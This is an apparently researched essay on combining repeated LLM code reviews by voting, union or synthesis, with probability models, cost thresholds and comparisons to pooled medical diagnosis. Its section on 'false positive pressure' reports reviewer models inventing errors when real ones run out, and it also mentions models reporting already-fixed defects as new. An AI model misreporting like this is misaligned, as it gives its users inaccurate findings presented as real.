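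According to Kaplan, the largest gains came in the fall of 2025, when Cursor replaced the fixed passes with an agent, a model that works in a loop and chooses which files to read and which tools to use. The change also required new prompts. Cursor had previously restrained the model to limit false positives, but the agent was too cautious, so the company told it to investigate every suspicious pattern.

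The switch suggests that looking up missing context can help more than taking several votes on the same diff. This is plausible, since many false findings in Zeng's sample came from overlooking the surrounding code, and extra votes don't supply that code. But Kaplan doesn't give a separate figure for the switch or report whether the old and new designs used the same amount of compute.

Cursor now offers extra compute in the form of longer reasoning. *Bugbot Effort Levels*, from May 2026, reports that Bugbot found an average of 0.7 bugs per run at the default setting and 0.95 at high effort. Users fixed more than 79% of the bugs found at the default setting. Cursor gives no such figure for high effort, so it is unclear how many of the additional findings were useful.

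In June 2026 Cursor moved Bugbot to its own model, Composer 2.5. The average review time fell from about five minutes to 90 seconds, and bugs per review rose from 0.56 to 0.62, according to Cursor's *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper*. In a longer announcement with the same title, Smale, Volkov and Zhao attribute the gains to the model's training and to improvements in the software around it. The June baseline of 0.56 doesn't match the 0.7 reported in May, so the two figures probably come from different samples or settings.

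Cursor's current documentation, *Bugbot*, mentions neither parallel passes nor a vote. The documented options concern effort and scope, though Cursor may still run several passes internally. Lalkaka, in *Introducing the Agent SDK* (October 2026), lists Bugbot among the agents that Cursor builds on its own framework. By default, Bugbot reviews only what has changed since its last review, and it reads the existing comments on the pull request to avoid repeating them, so successive reviews are sequential rounds rather than independent votes.

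### Combining reports without a vote

Zeng and colleagues tested a simpler design, Multi-Review, which has no count or threshold. The software runs a review tool n times and joins the reports end to end. A model then combines them into one report, with instructions to keep the valid points and discard the wrong ones. The model can presumably detect when the same issue appears in several reports, but no rule sets how much weight that agreement gets.

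They tried this because single runs were so inconsistent. Five runs of the same model had only 27 correct detections in common, and different models had 36 in common. The test set contains about 950 known issues, and nearly every model they tested finds more than a hundred of them in one run, so a rule requiring all five runs to agree would have discarded most of the correct findings. In Tal's result, 85% of the confirmed findings appeared in all five runs, probably because Tal matched findings more loosely and used small demonstration applications rather than real pull requests.

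With ten reports, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall rose by 119%, from 13.9% to 30.4%, and its F1 by 44%, from 15.3% to 21.9%. These figures imply that about 17% of its comments were correct, the same precision as for a single run, while the number of comments per pull request roughly doubled, from 0.8 to about 1.7. Multi-Review in effect behaved like a union of the reports in which the extra findings were as accurate as the original ones, which is better than simply pooling the lists would normally achieve. However, developers who already find the tool too noisy would get about twice as many false alarms.

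Voting might have improved precision but lost some of that recall. Zeng and colleagues didn't apply a vote to the same reports, so their experiment doesn't show whether voting works better than synthesis. Synthesis needs no explicit matching step, so nobody has to choose a matching rule. But nobody can see why a finding survived synthesis, whereas a k-of-n rule gives users a count they can inspect and a threshold they can change.

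The gains flattened after five reports, while the cost kept growing in proportion to the number of reviews. Five merged reports from Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an F1 of 20.5% at $0.0037 per pull request. A single run of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 19.4% at $0.0059, so the five merged reports scored slightly higher and cost 37% less. Merging five reports from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its F1 to 23.8%, the best result in the experiment. Ten merged reports from the open 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 14.7%, compared with 13.8% for a single run of the 32-billion-parameter version.

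Waiting time grew much less than cost. Writing the reports took about 39 seconds no matter how many ran in parallel, and merging them added 13 seconds for five reports or 24 for ten.

These models and prices date from 2025, and the cost advantage depends on which larger model is compared. GPT-5 reached 20.9% in a single run of the same tool, slightly more than the five merged reports from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

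## Why agreement between runs is evidence

Agreement between reviews is evidence because a single review is more likely to report a given real error than a given false finding. Across several runs, reports of real errors accumulate, while most false findings appear once or not at all. How much a second or third report adds depends on the catch rate r, the false repeat rate f and the number of reviewers. The number of reports a finding should need depends on these quantities and on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

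### From one review to a vote

Suppose each of three independent reviewers has a probability p of reporting a particular finding. For a real error p is r, and for a false finding it is f. All three report it with probability p³. Exactly two report it with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the reviewer who stays silent. A 2-of-3 rule therefore keeps the finding with probability:

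3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For any n and k, the binomial distribution gives:

P(kept) = sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n. For the union, the formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)^n, because the union misses a finding only if no reviewer reports it.

If each reviewer independently reports a finding with probability p, a 2-of-3 vote makes the finding more likely to be reported when p is above one half and less likely when p is below. The second and third reviewers can change the first reviewer's result only if they both disagree with it. With probability (1 − p)p², they add a finding the first reviewer missed, and with probability p(1 − p)², they remove one the first reviewer reported. The vote therefore changes the chance that the finding is reported by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive only when p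 is above one half.

In the `business_days` function, the vote therefore raises the catch rate for the Saturday error from an assumed 80% to 90%, but lowers the catch rate for the loop ending early from an assumed 30% to 22%.

### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

The same arithmetic underlies a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it for a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. If every member has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the members are right or wrong independently of each other, then the majority's probability of being right rises towards 1 as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties).

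Adding votes improves reliability slowly when members are only slightly better than chance. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives a bound in which the number of votes needed for a given reliability grows with 1/(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability that a member is right. By that bound, members who are right 55% of the time need four times as many votes as members who are right 60% of the time.

Fresh sessions alone don't guarantee independence because, as the encyclopedia points out, shared evidence or a shared perspective can mislead every voter at once.

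A reviewer can miss a real error or report a false one, so it must be right more than half the time on each kind of candidate finding, not just overall. Suppose there are 25 candidates, 5 of them real, and a reviewer reports each real error with probability r = 0.2 and each false finding with probability f = 0.1. On average it reports one of the real errors and stays silent on 18 of the 20 false findings, so it handles 19 of the 25 correctly, or 76%. Applying Condorcet's theorem to that 76% would wrongly predict that a large panel is almost always right. Only about a fifth of the reviewers report any given real error, so a large majority vote would reject all 25 candidates, which is correct for 80% of them but misses every real error.

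*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) analyzes this failure with examples such as animals deciding whether a predator is near. The proposed remedy is a quorum, a required share of the votes that need not be half. In a large group, a quorum between f and r gets both kinds of case right. A majority meets this condition only if f is below one half and r is above it.

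When r and f are close together, a threshold between them needs many reviews to separate real errors from false findings. With r = 0.2 and f = 0.1, requiring at least 15 reports from 100 reviews would keep about 92% of real errors and 7% of false findings. Few people would pay for 100 reviews of one code change, so for a small panel it makes more sense to calculate how many real errors and false findings each threshold would keep.

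### Strong and weak reviewers compared

Take an artifact with 5 real errors and 20 possible false findings, each with f = 0.1, so that a single review contains two false findings on average. A strong reviewer has a catch rate of 0.6 for every real error, and a weak one has a catch rate of 0.2. The binomial formula gives these expected counts:

| Reviewers | Rule | Real errors kept | False findings kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
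|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | One review | 3.00 | 2.00 | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Strong | 2-of-3 | 3.24 | 0.56 | 85% | 65% | 0.74 |
| Strong | Union of 3 | 4.68 | 5.42 | 46% | 94% | 0.62 |
| Weak | One review | 1.00 | 2.00 | 33% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Weak | 2-of-3 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 48% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Weak | Union of 3 | 2.44 | 5.42 | 31% | 49% | 0.38 |

With strong reviewers, majority voting helps mostly by removing false findings, and recall rises by only five points. With weak reviewers, voting still improves precision, but it discards about half of the few real errors a single review would have found. Its F1 falls below that of a single review, and the union of the reviews' findings scores best.

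On average, a single fresh review in Song's second experiment found 2.64 of the 5 planted errors, close to the strong reviewer's rate, but it also made 5.2 false reports. If every error had that average catch rate of 0.53, a 2-of-3 vote would leave recall almost unchanged at 54%, so nearly all the benefit would have to come from removing false findings. Zeng and colleagues measured 23% recall on real pull requests, which is closer to the weak reviewer's rate.

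The pattern in the table also appears outside code review. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model with three kinds of input, making three classifiers, to identify which speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. Requiring two of the classifiers to agree gave the highest precision, 93.0%. Accepting a positive answer from either of two gave the highest recall, 85.4%, and a majority of all three gave the best F1, 0.832. The majority was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the best single classifier. If the classifiers had the same individual accuracies but made independent errors, the majority would have been right 94% of the time, so shared errors removed most of the expected gain.

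### What each report adds to the odds

A program that only applies a threshold discards information, because a finding with three reports is more credible than one with two. Bayes' rule turns the number of reports into a probability that the finding is real. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a finding is real divided by the probability that it is false. In the example, 5 of the 25 candidates are real, so the prior odds are 1 to 4.

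A real error is r/f times as likely as a false finding to produce a report, so each report multiplies the odds by r/f. Each silence multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f). If m of n independent reviewers report the finding:

posterior odds = prior odds × (r/f)^m × ((1 − r)/(1 − f))^(n − m)

For strong reviewers, a report multiplies the odds by 6 and a silence by 4/9. Two reports and one silence give 1/4 × 36 × 4/9 = 4, or a probability of 80%. The other cases are:

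| Reports out of 3 | Probability that the finding is real, strong reviewers | Weak reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 15% |
| 1 | 23% | 28% |
| 2 | 80% | 47% |
| 3 | 98% | 67% |

A finding from a single strong reviewer has a 60% chance of being real if nobody else has looked. If two more strong reviewers look and don't report it, the chance falls to 23%. Silence from weak reviewers is much weaker evidence, since they miss most real errors. It takes about six silent weak reviewers to cancel one report, compared with about two strong ones. A majority vote treats one silence as cancelling one report in both cases, which is why it discards so many real errors when catch rates are low.

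One reviewer's silence exactly cancels another's report only if reviewers are equally reliable on real and false findings (r = 1 − f). In that case, only the margin of the vote matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. After an 8–6 split, the chance is 84.5%, the same as after a 2–0 vote.

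Disagreement is normal in a reliable panel. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, yet at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases. So disagreement among reviewers about a list is not a sign that the ensemble has failed.

If the panel mixes different models, their reports should not all count equally. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, show that the best rule gives each voter a weight based on its error rates. In the notation used here:

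weight = ln[r(1 − f) / (f(1 − r))]

The strong reviewer's weight is 2.6 and the weak one's is 0.8, so one strong report counts about as much as three weak ones. If all reviewers are equally good, the weights are equal and the best rule is a plain k-of-n threshold. Weighting only makes sense if somebody has measured each model's rates on artifacts with known errors.

Validation fits into the same calculation. Aksu shows that when a check accepts real findings more often than false ones, passing it multiplies the odds that a finding is real by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. Suppose a validator accepts 90% of real findings and 30% of false ones. If it accepts a finding that one of three strong reviewers reported, the odds triple and the probability rises from 23% to 47%. This holds only if the validator's mistakes are independent of the reviewers', which is doubtful when the same model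 does both jobs.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

Let M be the cost of missing a real error and A the cost of a false alarm. Dropping a finding has an expected cost of P(real) × M, and keeping it has an expected cost of P(false) × A. It is worth keeping if the first cost is larger, which means:

posterior odds > A / M

With three strong reviewers, the posterior odds are 0.30 after one report, 4 after two and 54 after three. If both mistakes are equally bad, the odds must exceed 1, which takes two reports. If a miss is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be in payment software, one report is enough. If a false alarm is more than four times as bad as a miss, the rule should require all three.

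For larger panels, combining this condition with the odds formula and solving for m gives the smallest number of reports that justifies keeping a finding:

m > [ln(A / (M × prior odds)) + n × ln((1 − f)/(1 − r))] / ln[r(1 − f) / (f(1 − r))]

For three strong reviewers and equal costs, the right-hand side is 1.47, so two reports suffice. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the general result, which also covers members of unequal ability.

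F1 also makes an implicit trade-off between misses and false alarms. It equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of real errors and reported findings, so adding a finding raises F1 if its probability of being real is more than half the current F1. For strong reviewers, the 2-of-3 vote has an F1 of 0.74, so an additional finding needs a probability above 37%. Findings reported in only one of the three reviews have a probability of 23%. For weak reviewers, the threshold is about 9%, and such findings have a probability of 28%, so including them raises F1.

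The union therefore has the best F1 for weak reviewers, but it isn't the best choice for every user. It misses 2.56 errors and raises 5.42 false alarms, for a total of about 8 mistakes. An empty report would have only 5 mistakes, because it would miss all 5 errors and raise no false alarms. The union beats the 2-of-3 vote only for users who consider a miss more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Many users of code review probably do, at least for serious bugs.

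More reviewers allow a finer choice of threshold. With eight reviewers and the same artifact, the results are:

| Rule | Real errors kept, strong | Real errors kept, weak | False findings kept | F1, strong | F1, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-8 | 99.9% | 83% | 57% | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 2-of-8 | 99% | 50% | 19% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 3-of-8 | 95% | 20% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 5-of-8 | 59% | 1% | 0.04% | 0.74 | 0.02 |

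The best threshold by F1 is three of eight for strong reviewers and two of eight for weak ones, both below the strict majority of five. With weak reviewers, a strict majority leaves an almost empty report, while Bugbot's original rule of two out of eight would keep half of the real errors.

The reviewers' instructions also change r and f. Suppose a stricter prompt lowers the strong reviewer's catch rate from 0.6 to 0.4 and its false repeat rate from 0.1 to 0.02. A team that kept its 2-of-3 vote would then score 0.52, because the vote would filter findings that the stricter prompt had already filtered. The union of three would score 0.78, slightly better than the 2-of-3 vote with the original prompt.

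This also explains why Marshall and colleagues appear to contradict the rule above, which requires more reports when false alarms do more harm. They recommend a quorum below one half in that case. In their model, each member responds to more harmful false alarms by becoming more cautious, so fewer members report even a real danger and the group has to act on fewer votes. If the reviewers' prompt and error rates stay fixed, the threshold should be higher when false alarms do more harm.

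### Pooled diagnosis in medicine

*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) tested quorum rules on 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist had decided alone whether the patient needed further examination, and the researchers knew which patients had cancer. On average, a radiologist flagged 76.2% of the cancers and 33.6% of the healthy cases.

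The researchers drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and combined their recorded decisions. They set the quorum on half the mammograms, tested it on the other half, and repeated the procedure 2,500 times. Groups of five could flag 86.1% of cancers with about the same false positive rate as a single reader. With a higher quorum, they could cut the false positive rate to 22.6% while catching about as many cancers as one reader. The groups also did better than their best member, and the gains leveled off at around nine readers.

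A plain majority also worked well, as expected when readers catch more than half of the cancers and flag fewer than half of the healthy cases. The adjustable quorum was somewhat more accurate overall, and weighting readers by past performance improved accuracy slightly further. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) found that pooling also helped with X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine.

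The mammogram results are good evidence that pooling separate judgments works in practice, and that it can reduce missed cancers and false alarms at the same time. They also show how much assuming independence can exaggerate the benefit. With the average rates above, five independent readers deciding by simple majority would catch 91% of cancers and flag only 21% of healthy cases. The real groups did worse on both measures, presumably because some images are hard for everyone.

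Model reviewers may gain less from voting than radiologists, who are different people with different training and experience. The radiologists also gave a yes-or-no verdict on each patient, so nobody had to match findings before counting votes. Calibration is probably the most useful part of the method for code review. A team can choose its threshold on artifacts with known errors and then test it on others, as Wolf and colleagues did with mammograms.

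### False findings that repeat, and verdicts that are consistently wrong

A vote removes false findings only if different reviews make different ones. In the worked example, each review contains two false findings on average, drawn from 20 possible ones, so two reviewers rarely report the same one. If every strong reviewer instead reported the same two false findings, a single review would still have an F1 of 0.60, but the 2-of-3 vote would keep both false findings and reach only 0.63 instead of 0.74.

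A vote can even make a false finding more likely to survive. If the imaginary TypeError in `business_days` had a false repeat rate of 0.7, a 2-of-3 vote would keep it 78% of the time. A rate this high is plausible when the prompt leaves out the code that would disprove the finding.

Voting makes a judgment more stable by averaging out the randomness between runs. Lu (2026) proves a version of this in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, for a randomized check that accepts each item either at least two thirds of the time or at most one third. Taking the majority of independent runs makes random errors rarer but doesn't change which items the check tends to accept. If the check tends to accept a wrong answer, the majority will accept it more reliably than a single run would. Lu therefore argues that repeated agreement can't by itself justify trust in a learned judge.

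*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects. Models read a research report or a log of a coding agent's work and judged whether it met one written requirement. Human annotators had labeled the correct answers. On the coding logs, taking nine votes from the same model instead of one raised the scores of five of the six models by 0.6 to 4.0 points, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. The sixth, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.6 points higher with three votes than with one, but 3.6 points lower with nine.

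They then divided that model's decisions according to whether its single answers were usually right. For the 80.2% of requirements where they were, seven votes gave the correct answer 99.6% of the time. For the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and 2.4% with seven. Part of this fall results from the method, because the researchers formed the groups from the same nine runs that supplied the votes. With all nine votes counted, accuracy in the second group is zero by definition. But the decline in the model's overall score doesn't depend on the grouping, and the binomial formula predicts such a decline when a substantial minority of judgments have p below one half.

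When the majority is wrong, the right answer may still be among the votes. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) collected 16 answers to each of 150 questions from each of three models. The majority was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 answers was right in 87.7%. In 43% of the cases where the majority was wrong, a better way of choosing among the answers could have found the correct one. In the other 57%, no answer was correct, which in a review corresponds to a real error that no run reported.

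## The experiment that compared further rounds with a two-of-three vote

Song's *More Rounds, More Noise*, from March 2026, comes closest to directly comparing parallel and sequential reviews. A 2-of-3 vote over single fresh reviews reached an F1 of 0.393, while the best design with a second round reached 0.303. Song concludes that one round is optimal and that spare compute should go to parallel reviews with a vote. Most of the 0.090 difference does not come from voting, so the evidence against a second round is much stronger than the evidence for the vote.

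### The designs and their scores

Song reused Claude Opus 4.6 and the 30 Korean artifacts from the earlier study of fresh sessions: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In the baseline, a fresh session reviewed each artifact once. Three other designs added a second round in a new session:

- **Questions only:** the second reviewer saw the artifact and the questions raised in the first round.
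- **Questions and answers:** it also saw answers from a session playing the author.
- **Pooled reviews:** it saw only the artifact, and Song combined its findings with those of the first review.

A pilot ran each design once on 10 artifacts. The main experiment ran each design three times on all 30, except for the pooled reviews, which ran once.

| Design | F1, main experiment | F1, pilot | Precision, pilot | Recall, pilot |
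|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 0.376 | 0.366 | 31% | 48% |
| Two rounds, questions only | 0.293 | 0.258 | 17% | 52% |
| Two rounds, questions and answers | 0.303 | 0.270 | 18% | 52% |
| Two fresh reviews, pooled | 0.263 | 0.241 | 15% | 56% |
| Three rounds, questions and answers | not run | 0.216 | 14% | 54% |

In the main experiment, one review beat the question-and-answer design (p < 0.001). Song dropped the three-round design after the pilot. In the pilot, three rounds found 27 of the 50 planted errors, two rounds found 26, and one round found 24.

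The counts per artifact in the main experiment show what the second round added. Values marked ≈ are calculated from the published averages.

| Design | Findings | Planted errors found | Repeats of those errors | False findings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 9.3 | 2.64 | ≈1.4 | 5.2 | 30% | 53% |
| Questions and answers | ≈15 | ≈3.0 | ≈3.5 | 8.5 | 20% | ≈61% |
| Two fresh reviews, pooled | 18.4 | ≈3 | ≈5.5 | ≈10 | ≈17% | ≈61% |

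Compared with one review, the question-and-answer design found about 0.4 more planted errors per artifact and reported 3.3 more false findings. Excluding repeats, about one in nine of the additional findings was a planted error, compared with one in three in a single review. A user would prefer the second round only if they considered a miss about eight times as bad as a false alarm. The gain in recall also depends on the matching program's setting. At the most permissive setting, one review had higher recall than the question-and-answer design.

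### False positive pressure and Review Target Drift

Song offers two explanations for the extra false findings. The first is false positive pressure. A prompt that asks for errors pushes the reviewer to report some, and a reviewer with no real ones left to report makes some up. Suppose the first review of `business_days` reported the Saturday error. A second reviewer that overlooks the early end of the loop may wrongly claim that the function fails when the clocks change, since an empty list of findings would look like a failure to do the job.

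A single review missed nearly half of the planted errors, and about two of the five remained after two rounds. The reviewer had run out of errors it could easily find, whereas Song describes the pressure as starting when the artifact's real errors have been exhausted. A second round might still have been useful if the reviewer had run the code or looked up the facts.

The second explanation is Review Target Drift, in which a reviewer that sees an earlier exchange starts criticizing the exchange instead of the artifact. For example, the first reviewer might ask whether `business_days` includes the end date, and the author's session might answer that it does. A drifting reviewer would complain that the answer lacks an example instead of checking it against the code, where `day < end` wrongly excludes the end date.

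The pilot prompt made drift likely because it told the second reviewer to verify the author's answers too. Song changed it to say that the answers were for reference only and that the reviewer should "focus on finding new errors in the artifact itself". False positives in the question-and-answer design fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact, and Song concluded that the problem was structural. However, the new wording may have reduced drift while increasing the pressure to report errors, since it explicitly tells the reviewer to find new ones. A prompt that allowed the second reviewer to return an empty list would better separate the effects of drift and pressure.

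The pooled reviews are also hard to reconcile with either explanation. Their second session had no earlier conversation to distract it and no earlier findings to add to, yet this design had the lowest F1. The combined list contained 18.4 findings, almost exactly twice the 9.3 of a single review, and about twice as many false ones, as one would expect from joining two ordinary reviews. The second review was probably no worse than the first, but it mostly found the same planted errors and added its own false alarms.

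Song also concludes that more information helps once a second round takes place, since the question-and-answer design scored highest of the three and the pooled reviews lowest. But the lead over the questions-only design is only 0.010, and the pooled reviews scored low at least partly because nothing filtered their combined list. If drift were the main problem, one would expect the question-and-answer design to score worst, because it had the longest conversation.

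Both mechanisms could still operate in other settings. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) examined code reviews with several rounds of changes and found that models sometimes relied on early comments or outdated code, then reported defects as new after programmers had fixed them. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026), which covers reviews of scientific papers, warns that searching further can add unsupported claims as well as expose missed problems. It recommends revising the current review before expanding it. A second round that checks the first list may therefore work better than one that only tries to extend it.

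### Where the vote's advantage comes from

Song did not collect new reviews for the vote. The three runs of the single-review design already existed, and the vote combined them. The gap between the question-and-answer design and the vote has two parts:

| Change | F1 before | F1 after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after one review | 0.303 | 0.376 | 0.073 |
| Combine three single reviews by a 2-of-3 vote | 0.376 | 0.393 | 0.017 |

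About four fifths of the advantage comes from omitting the second round. Song reports that the vote beat the question-and-answer design with p < 0.001, but does not report a test comparing the vote with a single review. Without one, it is unclear whether the remaining 0.017 is due to chance.

Voting gained even less when Song applied it to three runs of the question-and-answer design, raising F1 from 0.303 to 0.311. That is 0.082 lower than voting on three single reviews. This comparison is the fairest in the experiment because both sides use the same voting rule, and it strengthens the case against this particular second round. It also suggests that the vote removed few of the false findings the second round had added.

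The other comparisons change two things at once, because the parallel reviews in the winning ensemble had a filter and the ordinary two-round designs did not. When Song pooled two parallel reviews without a filter, they did worse than either design whose second reviewer saw the earlier questions, so separate sessions alone didn't produce the ensemble's advantage. A better experiment would compare, for example, three fresh reviews with three rounds, remove duplicates from both, and send every finding to the same validator.

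The designs also use different amounts of compute. A single review takes one call and the pooled reviews take two. The question-and-answer design takes two calls for reviews and at least one more for the author's answers, about as many as the three-review vote. Voting over three runs of that design takes at least nine calls. In these results, a single review achieves 96% of the three-review vote's F1, and the other two calls add the remaining 0.017.

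### Why the vote gained so little

If the reviews were independent, the vote would keep about 2.7 planted errors per artifact, only slightly more than a single review finds. The combined list would then have to contain around 8.7 findings to give an F1 of 0.393, only slightly fewer than the 9.3 in a single review. If false findings almost never appeared in more than one review, the vote would have removed nearly all of them and F1 would have been about 0.70.

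One possible reason is how Song counted findings. The appendix says a finding counts as a true positive if at least two of three runs agree, but it doesn't explain how the program matched false findings across runs or whether it dropped those that only one run reported. If the vote applied only to planted errors, it couldn't have removed false alarms, and the 0.393 would be weak evidence of how a real voting system performs.

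The other possibility is that many false findings recurred. Tal and colleagues published enough detail to estimate how much difference this makes. Of the findings outside the scanner's list, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs, 24 in two, 23 in three, 12 in four and 22 in all five. An average run therefore contained 71 of these extra findings. A 2-of-3 vote over randomly chosen runs would keep about 57, a reduction of only a fifth. Most of the distinct extra findings are rare, but recurring ones make up most of the extra findings in any one run. Some of the extra findings may be real, so this is only a rough guide to false alarms.

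Verdicts can repeat even more consistently. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) examined 167 cases in which a model had rejected a correct program and then reviewed it again. The model rejected the program again in 139 of them (83%). *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, recommends combining different models over running one model again. A gain as small as Song's is therefore plausible even if the program filtered the false findings correctly.

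### How the scoring penalizes longer lists

Song's rule on duplicates especially lowers the score of the pooled reviews. If two reviewers both find the Saturday error, the pooled list contains one true positive and one duplicate that reduces precision, whereas in a majority vote their agreement counts as evidence for the error.

Removing the duplicates and recalculating F1 from the average counts gives a rough correction. F1 rises from 0.37 to 0.41 for the single review, from 0.30 to 0.37 for the question-and-answer design, and from 0.26 to 0.34 for the pooled reviews. The order stays the same, but the single review's lead shrinks from about 0.07 to 0.04 over the question-and-answer design and from about 0.11 to 0.07 over the pooled reviews. The smaller gaps are more relevant because any real system would routinely merge duplicates.

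Planted errors create another bias that a recalculation cannot fix. The model that wrote the artifacts may also have made unplanned mistakes, and a reviewer that finds one is marked as reporting a false positive. This affects any review, but longer lists are more likely to include such findings. Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and judged all of them to be false, but this is a small sample of the more than 1,000 findings counted as false in the single-review and question-and-answer runs combined.

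The program can also give credit too easily. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song describes a matcher for the same artifacts that awards three points for naming the exact line of a planted error and requires only two for a match. The imaginary TypeError in `business_days` is on the same line as the Saturday error, so this matcher would count it as finding the Saturday error. The March experiment used a modified matcher, but if it kept this rule, some of the second round's extra recall could be accidental.

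The baseline had also changed since the earlier study, in which Song recorded an average of 4.5 findings per fresh review, compared with 9.3 in the March experiment. The improved matcher can't have caused this increase, so the March reviewers evidently produced longer lists, perhaps because of different prompts or settings. A further round might add more findings when a reviewer has stopped after four or five than when it has already listed nine.

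### Later evidence

Song later corrected the earlier study, but was still citing the first version of *More Rounds, More Noise* in October 2026. The October paper does not rely on either study's conclusions. Its audit covers records from the fresh-session study and from new reviews by other models, but not from the March rounds. In the October paper, Song also summarizes the March result as more false positives "without improving recall", although the original reports a recall gain of 0.08. There seems to be no independent replication of the March experiment.

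Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran a smaller test with a different kind of second round. Reviewers from two model families examined eight files with planted defects, three times each. In the second round, each reviewer rewrote its own list and could keep, correct, sharpen, add or drop findings. In one version, it also saw the list from the other model family.

| Second round | Planted defect found after round 1 | After round 2 | Claims after round 1 | After round 2 | False claims after round 2 |
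|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the other family's list | 15 of 24 runs | 18 of 24 | 146 | 178 | 0 |
| Without it | 20 of 24 runs | 22 of 24 | 136 | 192 | 1 |

The second round kept every planted defect that the first had found. The improvement was not significant in either version, and all five gains came from the same file. The two versions' first rounds used identical prompts but still differed by five detections, so ordinary variation between runs was larger than the effect of the second round.

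Comparisons between separate runs show that such a small test can easily mislead. The version without the other family's list beat a single pass by 22 detections to 14, with p = 0.017 if all 24 runs count as independent. But repeated runs on the same file tend to give the same result. When Kwon treated the eight files as the independent units, p rose to 0.0625, and correcting for several comparisons raised it to 0.25.

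Kwon's experiment produced far fewer false claims than Song's, but the two define "false" differently. Kwon had a local model judge whether each claim was true of the file. In a separate check, this judge rejected all 12 false claims that Kwon had constructed and kept 11 of 12 real ones. Song's rule would count each planted defect once and treat nearly everything else as an error by the reviewer. Under that rule, about 160 of the 178 claims in Kwon's first version would be false positives or duplicates, although the judge found none of the 178 false. A true claim can still be too trivial to report, so the judge's count probably makes the second round look better than a programmer would find it. Even so, some of the noise in Song's experiment may have been correct comments missing from the answer key.

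A larger experiment with newer models challenges the idea that repeated review necessarily gets noisier. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra read 110 programs that failed hidden tests and 150 that passed them. Each program got eight independent readings and was flagged if any reading raised a blocking objection. Going from one reading to eight raised the share of faulty programs flagged from 10.7% to 30.0%, and the share of correct programs flagged from about 4.5% to 16.0%.

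Recall rose by around 1.65 points for each additional percentage point of false alarms, and this ratio barely changed between the second reading and the eighth. Pooling independent reviews can therefore be reasonable even without a vote, if the user can tolerate the false alarms. A vote would have removed much of the benefit. Of the 33 faulty programs that at least one reading flagged, 17 had only one flag, so even a 2-of-8 rule would have missed them. However, these verdicts are on whole programs, so a reading that rejected a faulty program for the wrong reason would still count as correct.

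Dong also gives an example of a late round that found real errors. GPT-6 Astra had reviewed one of the project's research reports six times, with repairs between rounds, and approved it on the sixth. A seventh review of the unchanged report, with a different prompt, returned six further substantive findings. One was a count of 71 that should have been 67. There was no seventh review under the old prompt to compare with, so the additional findings could have come from the new prompt or just from another attempt.

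*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) records a similar pattern in work by coding agents. Six repeat reviews reported blocking problems after the previous review had reported none. The documents had changed between reviews and nobody had an answer key, so the new problems could have been invented by the reviewer, introduced by the revisions, or missed by the previous reviewer.

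## Why several reviewers can make the same mistake

Reviewers in separate sessions can't copy each other's mistakes, but they can still make the same one if an error in the work is hard for all of them to see, if they learned the same wrong rule in training, or if their shared prompt leaves out a fact they all need. A vote then counts that one mistake several times.

### Difficulty, training and the prompt

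Suppose half of the errors in an artifact are easy and half are hard, and a model catches each easy error with probability 0.9 and each hard one with probability 0.3. If it instead caught every error with the average probability, 0.6, a 2-of-3 vote would catch 65% of them. Here the vote catches 97% of the easy errors and 22% of the hard ones, or 59% overall. The runs don't influence each other, but they tend to miss the same errors because some errors are harder for the model to catch.

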